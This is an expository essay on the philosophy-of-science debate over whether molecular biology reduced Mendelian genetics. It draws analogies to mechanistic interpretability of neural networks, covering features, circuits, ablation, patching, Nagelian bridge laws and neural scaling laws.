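# The reduction of Mendelian genetics to molecular biology as a precedent for neural network interpretability

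## Classical genetics, molecular genetics and the study of neural networks

Classical genetics is the study of inheritance through breeding experiments. It began with Gregor Mendel's crosses of garden peas, published in 1866, and matured between 1910 and about 1930 in Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit fly laboratory. Molecular genetics is the study of how DNA is copied, expressed and regulated, and includes the methods built on that knowledge. From the late 1960s, philosophers of science argued over whether molecular genetics had *reduced* classical genetics, meaning roughly that facts about DNA could account for the results of the earlier breeding experiments. Kenneth Schaffner held that such a reduction was under way. David Hull denied it, and most philosophers who later took up the question sided with Hull.

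The argument may bear on mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field whose researchers try to explain what an artificial neural network does by finding the parts inside it that are responsible. They hope to connect a lower level, made of numbers and arithmetic, to a higher level, at which a program translates a sentence or answers a question. The philosophers of genetics were not writing about neural networks, so any lessons carry over mostly by analogy, and the analogy may hold at some points and fail at others. Judging it requires a working knowledge of both fields.

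### Genes, alleles and chromosomes

Morgan's school used the word "gene" for a unit of inheritance with a fixed place on a chromosome. Chromosomes are threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus. A fruit fly has four pairs, with one member of each pair from the mother and one from the father. A gene's place on its chromosome is its locus. Because chromosomes come in pairs, genes do too (the sex chromosomes of males are an exception), and the two copies may differ. The alternative forms of a gene are its alleles. A fly's alleles make up its genotype, and its observable traits, such as eye color, make up its phenotype.

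The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* illustrates these terms with one of the Morgan group's crosses. Wild flies have red eyes, and flies with two copies of an allele called *pr* have purple eyes. Flies with one *pr* and one normal allele, written +, have red eyes like those with two normal alleles, so geneticists call red dominant and purple recessive. Morgan's coworkers mated red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. The classical explanation first follows the alleles. Every mother was +/+ and every father *pr*/*pr*, so every offspring inherited one + and one *pr*. The explanation then infers the phenotype. Because *pr* is recessive, a +/*pr* fly has red eyes. This reasoning doesn't depend on what a gene consists of or how it colors an eye, so classical geneticists were able to spend decades building a science of heredity while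 leaving both questions open.

The transmission of alleles depends on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. In ordinary cell division, every chromosome splits in two and each daughter cell gets a full double set. In meiosis, the chromosomes first come together in their pairs, and then the members of each pair separate, so that an egg or a sperm ends up with one chromosome of each kind. Fertilization restores the double set. Morgan, Sturtevant and colleagues (1915), in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, credit W. Sutton with first presenting, in 1902, the modern form of the idea that hereditary units behave as they do because chromosomes carry them.

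### Mendel's two laws, and where linkage breaks one of them

Mendel knew nothing of meiosis, and the evidence in his *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* consists of counts. He crossed pea plants that bred true for round seeds with pea plants that bred true for wrinkled seeds, and all the hybrid seeds were round. The hybrids then fertilized themselves, as pea plants normally do, and 253 of them produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The wrinkled form had disappeared for one generation and returned unchanged in the next.

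*R* stands for the allele that goes with round seeds and *r* for the one that goes with wrinkled seeds. A hybrid is *Rr*. According to the law of segregation, the two alleles of a pair separate when the plant makes its germ cells, and neither has altered the other. Half the germ cells then carry *R* and half carry *r*. If they meet at random, a quarter of the offspring are *RR*, a half are *Rr* and a quarter are *rr*. Since both *RR* and *Rr* seeds are round, round seeds outnumber wrinkled ones three to one. It also follows that a third of the round seeds should breed true and two thirds should not, although the two kinds look alike. Mendel tested this by raising 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 bore only round seeds and 372 bore both kinds, against an expected 188 and 377.

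Under the law of independent assortment, the way one pair of alleles separates does not affect the way another does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of two traits shows the dominant form three times in four, the four combinations should appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel followed seed shape and seed color in the offspring of 15 hybrid plants and counted 315 round yellow seeds, 108 round green, 101 wrinkled yellow and 32 wrinkled green. The expected numbers are about 313, 104, 104 and 35. He tested the law more directly by crossing the hybrids back to plants with wrinkled green seeds. These plants contribute only recessive alleles, so the resulting seeds show which kinds of germ cells the hybrids made. If the hybrids made all four kinds equally often, the four kinds of seed should be equally common, and Mendel counted 31, 26, 27 and 26.

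Independent assortment is false as a general law. In 1906 William Bateson and Reginald Punnett crossed sweet peas that had purple flowers and long pollen grains with others that had red flowers and round pollen grains, and found that factors from the same parent tended to stay together, which geneticists call linkage. The chromosome theory explains this, since genes on the same chromosome should travel together through meiosis. It also predicts that a species should have one group of linked genes for each pair of chromosomes. *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan and Bridges, 1916) reviewed the evidence in flies, where over a hundred traits had fallen into four groups, matching the fly's four pairs of chromosomes.

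Linkage is rarely complete. The teaching site HippoCampus describes a cross in which Morgan followed eye color and body color. He took flies that had inherited the alleles for red eyes and brown body from one parent and those for purple eyes and black body from the other, and mated them with purple-eyed, black-bodied flies. Independent assortment would have produced 25 percent of each combination, and complete linkage would have produced only the two original combinations, at 50 percent each. Morgan found 47 percent of each original combination and 3 percent of each new one. The new combinations come from crossing over, the exchange of corresponding pieces between paired chromosomes during meiosis. Morgan and Bridges reported that the fly's X chromosomes cross over in about 60 percent of cases, and that a double exchange happens in no more than about 10 percent. The farther apart two genes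 are on a chromosome, the more often an exchange falls between them, so genes at opposite ends can assort almost as freely as genes on different chromosomes.

Peas have seven pairs of chromosomes, but Mendel's seven traits are not each on a different pair, so this cannot explain why his results were so clean. *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places seed shape on chromosome 3 and seed color on chromosome 2, which fits the counts above. However, it also places pod color on chromosome 3, and it places none of the seven traits on chromosome 7.

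Morgan and Bridges concluded that segregation was the real discovery, and that the ratios that depend on free assortment had distracted people from it. Segregation held for every pair of alleles they had studied, but independent assortment held only for genes on different chromosomes or far apart on the same one. So the theory that molecular biology was later supposed to reduce had already been corrected once. Breeding experiments revealed the exceptions, and the chromosomes biologists saw under the microscope offered an explanation, well before anyone knew what DNA did.

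### DNA, proteins and gene regulation

DNA is a long molecule made of two paired chains. Each chain is a sequence of four kinds of nucleotide, labelled A, T, G and C. An A on one chain pairs with a T on the other, and a G with a C. When the chains separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, producing two copies of the original. Copying errors are one source of mutations.

In molecular terms, a gene is roughly a stretch of DNA that serves as a template for a useful product. In transcription, the cell makes an RNA molecule whose sequence corresponds to that of the gene. Some RNA molecules are useful themselves, but many others are used in translation, in which the cell assembles a chain of amino acids, one for each successive group of three nucleotides in the RNA. The chain folds into a protein. Proteins do much of the cell's work, such as speeding up chemical reactions (as enzymes),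 forming structures and carrying signals.

Most cells in a plant or animal contain the same DNA but make different proteins in different amounts. Gene regulation is the control of when, where and how much cells transcribe a gene and use its product. Part of that control depends on regulatory regions, which are stretches of DNA near the gene where proteins called transcription factors attach. A mutation can therefore change a trait in at least two ways. It can alter the protein, or it can alter only how much of it the cell makes.

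Mendel's own peas provide examples of both. In wrinkled peas, according to Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, a piece of mobile DNA about 800 nucleotides long has landed in the gene for a starch-branching enzyme. A Macmillan genetics textbook explains how this wrinkles the seed coat. The altered gene yields an inactive enzyme, so the pea fails to turn straight starch into branched starch, and sucrose builds up. The sugary seed takes in water and swells, then wrinkles when it dries out. Dwarf plants have short stems because of a single changed nucleotide, according to Sussmilch and colleagues. The change replaces one amino acid in an enzyme that activates a growth hormone, leaving the enzyme only partly active.

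Yellow pods result from altered gene expression. Feng and colleagues found that every yellow-podded line in a large British collection lacked the same stretch of about 100,000 nucleotides next to a gene called *ChlG*, whose enzyme helps make chlorophyll. *ChlG* itself was intact and coded for the same protein as in green-podded plants. But without the neighboring stretch, the cell produced mostly garbled RNA from the gene, and usable RNA in the pods fell to about 6 percent of normal. The gene behind flower color acts less directly, since its product is a transcription factor that controls where the plant uses a family of pigment genes.

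These successes involve traits that Mendel chose because their forms were easy to tell apart. He left out any character that varied by "more or less". The 2026 article *Beyond Mendel* points out that Feng and colleagues also analyzed 72 other pea traits, which involve anything from several genes to a great many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the basic theory of molecular genetics contains no general rule for getting from a difference in a protein or regulatory region to a difference in a trait, because that depends on how the organism develops and on its surroundings. Explaining how a difference in an enzyme makes peas wrinkled therefore required knowledge of pea physiology.

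### Neural networks and their parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to a target, and no engineer decides what any particular neuron will respond to.

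Large language models have another kind of component, the attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. These models work on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and then adds in a mixture of information from those tokens. A head might, for instance, bring information about a person's name forward to the point in the sentence where the name is about to recur. Each layer has many heads. The model's final output is a probability for every token that could come next.

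Interpretability researchers describe the inner workings of a neural network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or computation that the network represents in its internal activity. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give the standard example of a curve detector in an image-recognition network, which responds to pictures that contain a curve. In the simplest case, one neuron would correspond to one feature. In practice, they write, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers define a feature more generally as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. If **h** is the list of activations in a layer and **d** is a list of the same length defining the direction, the dot product **h**·**d** measures how strongly the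 feature is present.

A circuit is a set of connected network components said to carry out a particular task. Formally, if the whole network is a graph with components as nodes and weighted connections as edges, a circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them. Researchers hope to find subgraphs that are small enough to understand and that account for most of the network's performance on some recognizable task. In one example, curve detectors feed into detectors for more complicated shapes.

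To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it and see how the output changes. Ablation removes the component's activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the same component's activity on another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, saves the activation of one attention head, and substitutes it for that head's activation when the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer shifts toward "Rome", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Ablation resembles a mutation that knocks out an enzyme, and patching resembles swapping one allele for another, though a network gives the experimenter far better access. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025),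 in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark that a researcher can intervene at any point in a network, to arbitrary precision, and repeat the experiment perfectly.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say more specifically that it should explain how the network generalizes, that is, why training on certain examples leads it to treat a new one in one way rather than another.

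### Three claims called reductionism

People can mean quite different things when they call genetics or interpretability reductionist programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes ontological, methodological and epistemic reduction, and warns that none of them straightforwardly implies another.

**Ontological reduction** is the claim that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Philosophers usually put part of this in terms of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. Two organisms alike in every molecule and placed in the same surroundings, for example, could not have different eye colors. Ontological reduction usually also includes the claim that every *particular* biological process, such as the coloring of this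 fly's eye, is some particular physical and chemical process. A stronger version, on which every *type* of biological process is one type of chemical process, is much harder to defend. Most biologists and philosophers today accept the weaker version by default, and few still defend its rival, vitalism, which holds that living things have special forces of their own.

Whether supervenience holds depends on what the base includes. A plant's traits do not supervene on its DNA alone, since two plants with the same DNA can grow to different heights in different soils. Someone can therefore accept ontological reduction and still think genes are much overrated. In some cases, even all of a thing's molecules are too narrow a base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy is still a forgery, because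 being an El Greco depends on who painted it.

The ontological claim is about as certain for a neural network as such claims can be. In a language model, the architecture, weights and input together fix the probability of each possible next token. A program then picks a token, often by a random draw (sampling). The same weights, input and draw yield the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and no one proposes that anything else is involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly describe networks as deterministic functions whose properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts.

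The forger example leaves open what a network's activations represent. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, a pattern of activations represents something only if it corresponds in the right way to the input data and, through the data, to the outside world. If so, the activations of two networks with identical weights could represent different things when one network's inputs encode images and the other's encode sounds. Outputs supervene on the weights, the input and the random draw, but what a feature represents may also depend on where the data came from. This is no reason to believe in anything beyond the arithmetic, but the arithmetic alone may not settle what a feature should be called.

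Supervenience is also a weak result. It guarantees that some function leads from the lower-level facts to the higher-level ones, but not that anyone could write the function down or learn anything from it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an early worry that supervenience might only indicate that one set of facts determines another, without being the determining relation itself. This weakness is clearer in networks than in organisms. In biology, the function from molecules to traits is mostly unknown, so one might blame any failure of understanding on missing data, but a network's function is stored on disk and anyone with the hardware can run it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this as an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism", since researchers know every part of the system and still do not understand it.

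**Methodological reduction** is the advice to investigate a system at the lowest possible level and to take it apart to see what each component contributes. This advice does not follow from the ontological claim that an organism consists of molecules, because starting with the molecules may not be the quickest way to understand the organism. Some philosophers of biology, especially William Wimsatt, have also argued that working exclusively from the bottom up introduces its own biases.

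The record in genetics is mixed from the start. Morgan and colleagues put chromosomes at the center of their book, yet conceded in the preface that every one of their assumptions about heredity could also stand without chromosomes. "Why then, we are often asked, do you drag in the chromosomes?" they wrote. They answered that chromosomes provide exactly the mechanism that Mendel's laws call for, and that as biologists they cared about cells as well as formulas. They worked on both levels and used each to correct the other, as molecular geneticists still do. When Feng and colleagues tested whether *ChlG* was Mendel's pod-color gene, the sequence alone did not settle the question, so they ran a breeding experiment whose logic Mendel would have followed easily. They crossed yellow-podded plants with plants that carried one broken copy of *ChlG*. If pod color depended on some other gene, each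 parent would supply what the other lacked and all the offspring would have green pods. If it depended on *ChlG*, the offspring that inherited the broken copy would have no fully working version and would have yellow pods. Ten of the 16 offspring had yellow pods, and those were the ones with the broken copy.

The advice to go to the lowest level leaves nothing to discover in a neural network, because every multiplication is known in advance. Researchers look for features above the level of the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these features with subatomic particles, which nobody observes directly and which investigators must posit to explain what they do observe. This reverses the order of discovery in genetics, where the patterns of inheritance were found decades before the molecules. Researchers can still choose between starting from components such as neurons and attention heads and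 building upward, and starting from a behavior and asking what inside the network varies with it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe both approaches in the same field. Researchers map components to steps of an algorithm and build up from there, but they begin with a mechanism between input and output that they want to explain.

**Epistemic reduction** is the claim that what we know about the higher level can be explained by, or derived from, what we know about the lower. Most of the quarrel over genetics was about this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it further into theory reduction and explanatory reduction. In theory reduction, one derives the laws of one theory from those of another, using added statements that connect their terms, as Ernest Nagel required in 1961. In explanatory reduction, one explains higher-level facts by lower-level ones and need not derive any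 laws. An example can provide the second without the first. The account of the starch-branching enzyme is an excellent lower-level explanation of why *rr* seeds wrinkle, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of a hybrid's seeds are *rr*, which is the subject of Mendel's law.

Interpretability has little that corresponds to Mendel's laws. The law of segregation describes what a hybrid pea will produce. Researchers have found regularities in networks, such as the smooth improvement of performance with size and training data, but these do not describe how a given network will handle a given input. It is therefore more natural to read the field as pursuing explanatory reduction, in which researchers find features and circuits and use them to explain particular behaviors. This raises the question of which lower level should provide the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the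 neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the algorithm's physical or numerical implementation. Researchers know a network's implementation and are trying to find its algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more of an explanation than behavioral faithfulness, which means giving the same outputs as the network. It must also be explanatorily faithful, which means that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different procedures, and an account of one would be behaviorally faithful to the other but wrong about how it works. The ontological claim doesn't help settle whether there is a faithful explanation that a person could also follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism assumes that there is, because it holds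 that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize. They present the principle as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If the conjecture were false for some network, every output would still follow from the weights, the input and the draw, but there might be no explanation of the network's behavior that was both accurate and short enough to grasp.

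## Deriving the laws of inheritance from molecular theory

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel set out the account of theory reduction that Schaffner and Hull later argued about. His main example was the reduction of thermodynamics, the science of heat, to mechanics. Nagel held that many reductions are not puzzling, such as when Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies, since both theories already described positions, speeds and times. A reduction is puzzling when the older theory uses a term that the newer one lacks, such as "temperature", because a conclusion about temperature cannot be deduced from premises that never mention it.

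Nagel set two formal conditions for reduction. Connectability requires added assumptions, which later writers call bridge laws, that link each term the newer theory lacks to terms it has. Derivability requires that the laws of the older theory follow logically from the newer theory and the bridge laws. Winther (2009) notes in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction* that derivability entails connectability but not the reverse, so a scientist might know what every term refers to and still be unable to derive a single law. Both conditions also presuppose that someone has written the two theories as explicit statements with settled meanings. Nagel conceded that few working sciences do this and called it an ideal demand.

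### The ideal gas law

Physicists want to derive the law pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant of nature. (Nagel writes pV = kT, where k depends on the amount of gas.) The law implies, for instance, that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure.

The kinetic theory treats a gas as tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they collide. Suppose a molecule of mass m moves back and forth along a box of length L at speed v. Each time it bounces off the end wall it transfers momentum 2mv, and it returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of Nm/V times the average of v², where V is the volume of the box.

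Here v is only the speed along one direction. Nagel adds a statistical assumption about where the molecules are and how fast they move, which amounts to saying that no position or direction is favored. The average of v² is then one third of the average squared speed in all three directions. Since kinetic energy is half the mass times the squared speed, the result is

pV = (2/3) × N × (mean kinetic energy).

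So far the argument contains only mechanics and statistics. The bridge law now sets

mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT,

and substituting it into the first equation yields pV = NkT.

*The Reduction of Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Anderson on Nagel's chapter, describes three kinds of statement that the bridge law could be. It could be true by the meaning of the words, but Nagel rules this out because people who say that their milk is at 10 degrees are not talking about molecules. It could be a convention that gives the unobservable energy of molecules a measurable counterpart. Or it could be a factual hypothesis, which experimenters can test if they have another way of determining the energy. Nagel thinks that either of the last two can be right, depending on how one sets out the theory. In both cases, a physicist cannot obtain the reduction by redefining "temperature" as molecular energy,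 because temperature in the old sense was what needed explaining. For the same reason, announcing that "gene" now means a piece of DNA would not reduce genetics to molecular biology.

Nagel also gave informal conditions for distinguishing important reductions from trivial ones. The reducing theory should have independent evidence, and the reduction should unify known laws and help to find new ones. Whether a reduction is possible also depends on how far the theories have developed. Thermodynamics is reducible to nineteenth-century mechanics but not to eighteenth-century mechanics, so if genetics failed to reduce to the molecular biology of the 1960s, it might still reduce to a later version.

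### Schaffner's corrected theory

Even in physics, an old law can seldom be derived exactly from a newer theory. Under Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory their acceleration increases slightly as they near the Earth. Strictly speaking, the two conflict, so Newton's theory, if consistent, cannot imply Galileo's law. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend concluded that supposed reductions are replacements, in which the old terms have no exact equivalents in the new theory.

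Schaffner answered that the new theory needs to yield only a corrected version of the old one. Winther describes the model as a deduction of the corrected theory from the reducing theory, a set of "reduction functions" (Schaffner's name for bridge laws) and various initial conditions. Two constraints keep the deduction from being too easy. The corrected theory must closely resemble the original, because otherwise the original has been abandoned. Each reduction function must also match one term of the corrected theory with one term of the reducing theory, so that both terms refer to exactly the same things.

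Schaffner presented the general model in 1967, soon after biologists had worked out how DNA sequences correspond to amino acid sequences. Schaffner (1969), in *The Watson-Crick model and reductionism*, took up genetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed that a corrected version of classical genetics was being reduced to molecular genetics, much as thermodynamics had been reduced to mechanics. The revised model looks well suited to genetics because Mendel's second law was false as it stood and Morgan's school had already corrected it.

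Schaffner's worked example of a reduction function equates the classical statement that one allele is dominant over another with a statement about DNA sequences, the amino acid sequences they chemically cause, and the effects of having one or two copies. For seed shape in peas, the molecular statement would be that a single working copy of the gene for the starch-branching enzyme is enough to keep the seed round. According to Winther, Hull complained that this was basically the only reduction function Schaffner provided. Hull also doubted that one-to-one matches existed for the other terms. Ruse (1976), in *Reduction in Genetics*, quotes Hull as calling the whole approach "inadequate at best, wrong-headed at worst".

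Winther grants Schaffner the one-to-one matches but raises a different objection. The corrected theory has to be close to classical genetics to count as a version of it, and close to molecular genetics for the terms to match. If the two theories are far apart, as they are when a reduction is interesting, no corrected theory can be close to both. A simple reduction function for dominance then only moves the complexity somewhere else, such as into the unstated background conditions or the step from the original theory to the corrected one. This is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has a measure of the distance between theories, and Winther allows that some pairs might be close enough to avoid the problem. The correction to Mendel's second law is small, since it just adds that the genes must be on different chromosomes.

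### The missing premises for Mendel's second law

The corrected law concerns an organism with alleles *A* and *a* at one locus, and *B* and *b* at another locus on a different pair of chromosomes. It should produce four kinds of germ cell, *AB*, *Ab*, *aB* and *ab*, in equal numbers. A derivation could start from these premises:

1. Each allele is a stretch of DNA at a fixed place in a chromosome.
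2. The cell copies that DNA faithfully before it makes germ cells.
3. Each germ cell gets one of the two alleles at each locus, and either is equally likely.
4. Which allele it gets from one pair of chromosomes has no bearing on which it gets from the other pair.

By the third premise, *A* and *B* each have a chance of one half. By the fourth, the chance of *AB* is one half times one half, or one quarter, as is the chance of each of the other three combinations. Crossing over doesn't change these chances, because it exchanges pieces within a pair and each germ cell still gets one allele from each locus.

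Molecular genetics supplies the first two premises, but its basic theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, doesn't cover how chromosomes move when a cell divides. The derivation depends almost entirely on the third and fourth premises, which come from cytology, the study of cells. Biologists had both decades before they knew what a gene was. A complete molecular derivation would have to derive these two premises from the chemistry of the spindle, the threads along which chromosomes move apart. That would require further bridge laws for "chromosome pair", "germ cell" and "meiosis".

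Both premises also have exceptions. Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, mentions an allele in the house mouse that gets into 95 percent of the sperm of males with only one copy of it. Chromosomes from different pairs also occasionally fail to separate independently, for reasons that were poorly understood in 1984. The derivation therefore needs another premise that excludes such cases. Schaffner's model allows this premise among the initial conditions, but it would have to be stated in molecular terms, and nobody could have done that in 1969.

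Kitcher thinks the derivation fails even earlier, because "gene" has no suitable molecular description. Mendel's second law has roughly the form "if x and y are genes, then x and y assort independently". To derive it, a reductionist needs a molecular description M that fits every gene, and a law that any two things that fit M assort independently. "Made of DNA or RNA" fits every gene, but the law would then have to hold for any two segments of DNA or RNA, which is hopeless. A narrower description would have to pick out genes by their molecular structure, and Kitcher argues that they have no structure in common.

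This argument works against the law in its original form but is weaker against the corrected one. If M is "a stretch of DNA in a chromosome", the second premise is that any two such stretches on different pairs of chromosomes assort independently. That is about as true as the corrected law, because DNA that belongs to no gene travels with its chromosome just as genes do. Geneticists depend on this when they use such DNA as markers to locate genes. For this law, then, a reductionist can manage without a molecular definition of "gene", but the gap about how chromosomes move remains.

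### The lac operon

Kimbrough (1979), in *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology*, tested Nagel's analysis on the lactose operon (lac operon) of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a group of neighboring genes that the cell uses to digest the sugar lactose. The operon includes a short region, the operator, where a protein can attach and stop the cell from transcribing the genes. Geneticists had by then determined the complete nucleotide sequence of two genes in the operon. Kimbrough argued that if any example in genetics fit Nagel's analysis, this one should, but found that Nagel's formal conditions did not apply to it. This suggests that the obstacle was not missing data.

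Kimbrough proposed instead that genetics had been partially reduced in a "token-token" sense, where a token is a particular instance of a type. On this view, a particular gene in a particular bacterium is a particular stretch of DNA, whether or not genes in general correspond to any one kind of molecule.

A complete sequence would be of little use to Nagel because it describes one stretch of DNA in one species. Geneticists' questions about the operon are equally specific, for example why a bacterium with a damaged operator makes the enzymes when there is no lactose. The molecular explanation (the protein that should block transcription has nowhere to attach) is excellent, but it doesn't derive one general law from another. The operon also couldn't have tested Mendel's laws, because *E. coli* has no paired chromosomes and no meiosis. The classical laws of transmission had never applied to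 the organism whose genes molecular biologists understood best.

### Kitcher's objection that there are no laws to derive

Kitcher breaks the reductionist position into three claims: that classical genetics contains general laws about the transmission of genes, that bridge laws can connect its vocabulary to that of molecular biology, and that deriving the laws from molecular biology would explain why they hold. He rejects all three and considers the failure of the first the most fundamental.

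General laws about genes are hard to find in geneticists' papers and textbooks, which are full of information about where particular genes lie in fruit flies or maize, what various mutations do, and how often two genes recombine. Even Hull, when saying what classical genetics was, described its subject matter and its method of crossing organisms but listed no laws.

Mendel's second law is the obvious counterexample. Kitcher objects mainly that the law stopped mattering, and only secondarily that it is false, since many sciences make good use of approximate laws. Once geneticists understood meiosis, they could work out how genes are transmitted in any case by following the chromosomes. The same method worked for organisms with one, two or more sets of chromosomes, for sexual and asexual reproduction, and for genes on the same chromosome or on different ones. The corrected second law only states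 the method's result in one easy case. After Morgan, a major research problem was how genes are arranged on a *single* chromosome, and the corrected law has no implications for that.

Kitcher therefore describes classical genetics as a practice with a language, a set of accepted statements, a set of questions and some patterns of reasoning for answering them. The central questions are what Kitcher calls pedigree problems, in which a geneticist knows how a trait is distributed over several generations and wants to explain or predict the distribution. The geneticist starts with a hypothesis that specifies how many loci and alleles are involved, which genotypes produce which traits, how the genes are arranged on the chromosomes, and which individuals have which genotypes. They then use cytology and the laws of probability to work out the expected offspring, and compare the result with the data.

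Morgan's cross for eye color and body color fits this pattern. The hypothesis is that there are two loci on the same chromosome with two alleles each, that red eyes and brown bodies are dominant, and that 6 percent of the hybrids' germ cells carry a new combination of alleles. The proportions Morgan counted follow from this hypothesis and the parents' genotypes. Kitcher argues that a student who can apply the pattern to an unfamiliar organism knows classical genetics, even if the student cannot recite any of its laws.

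On this account, the discoveries that refuted Mendel's rules left the theory intact but changed which hypotheses geneticists would consider. At first, a hypothesis had to assign one locus to each trait. Geneticists dropped this requirement after they found traits that depend on several genes and genes that affect several traits.

This is a convincing description of what geneticists did, but how much it damages reductionism depends on where classical genetics ends and cytology begins. Kitcher's pattern of reasoning assumes the principles of meiosis, which are general statements that someone might try to derive. Kitcher treats them as constraints from cytology, but Morgan's school put chromosomes at the center of its own theory. If the principles of meiosis belong to classical genetics, then classical genetics does contain generalizations for molecular biology to derive, though they are about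 chromosomes and have known exceptions. Winther cautions against extending the objection to all of biology, because several philosophers have defended the existence of mathematical laws in evolutionary theory and ecology.

### The later defense of Nagel

By the 1990s most philosophers of biology had given up on theory reduction, but some general philosophers of science have since defended it. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's afraid of Nagelian reduction?*, argue that Nagel's account correctly analyzes how one theory reduces to another. In their view, the familiar difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or turn out to be substantive philosophical questions that do not refute the account. Their version, which they call the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model, includes Schaffner's revision.

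In *Confirmation and reduction*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2011) also explain what a reduction is good for. They represent the two theories and their evidence as a network of probabilities, before and after the reduction. Once the reduction is made, evidence for either theory also supports the other. Measurements of gas pressure, for example, then support the kinetic theory, and evidence for molecules supports the gas law. *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence* (van Basshuysen, 2014) builds on the related idea that scientists pursue reductions to make their theories more coherent with one another.

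Some of Nagel's defenders think his model doesn't need Schaffner's amendment. *Ernest Nagel's Model of Reduction and Theory Change* argues that the original model handles changing theories well, and better than Schaffner's does. Applying the same fixed conditions to the two sciences at different dates gives a series of reductions, some more successful than others.

None of this shows that Schaffner was right about genetics. A definition of reduction can be correct even if genetics does not satisfy it, and the standard example in this literature is still thermodynamics. The benefit that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues describe may also be achievable with less work. In Feng and colleagues' work on pod color, a breeding experiment supported a molecular hypothesis and the molecular data explained the results of the cross, although nobody had derived a law.

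### What would be the reduced theory for a neural network?

Applying Nagel's model to neural networks requires specifying which laws to derive. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed list of candidates. It argues that a mathematical theory of training, "learning mechanics", is emerging, and compares the theory's empirical laws to those of Boyle, Kepler and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and explained only later.

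Their leading example is the neural scaling laws. A network's test loss, its average error on data it did not train on, falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Each doubling of the network's size therefore reduces the loss by the same factor, as long as data and computation are not the limiting factors. The scaling laws are compact regularities, as pV = NkT was before the kinetic theory, but they have not yet been derived. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from the properties of the data and the network.

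Theorists have partly derived another of their laws. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss in steps whose size depends on a constant called the learning rate, η. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. When training uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises and then hovers near 2/η. Near the bottom of a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last, which explains why 2/η is a boundary. Further work explains why training settles there instead of diverging, but Simon and colleagues report that the initial rise still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

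These derivations would need no troublesome bridge laws, because loss, sharpness and learning rate are all defined in terms of the weights, the data and the training procedure. They would therefore resemble the reduction of Galileo's laws to Newton's more than the reduction of heat to molecular motion. But the neural network laws describe averages over many examples, or the course of training, and a derivation could succeed without mentioning any feature or circuit.

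Simon and colleagues accept this division of labor. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They judge that interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science", and they list formally defining "feature" as an open problem. Nagel, who demanded explicit statements, would require that definition at the outset. They hope learning mechanics will show when interpretability's working assumptions hold, for example that features correspond to directions in activation space or that only a few are active on any input. In that project, the theory supplied by interpretability would be reduced to an account of training.

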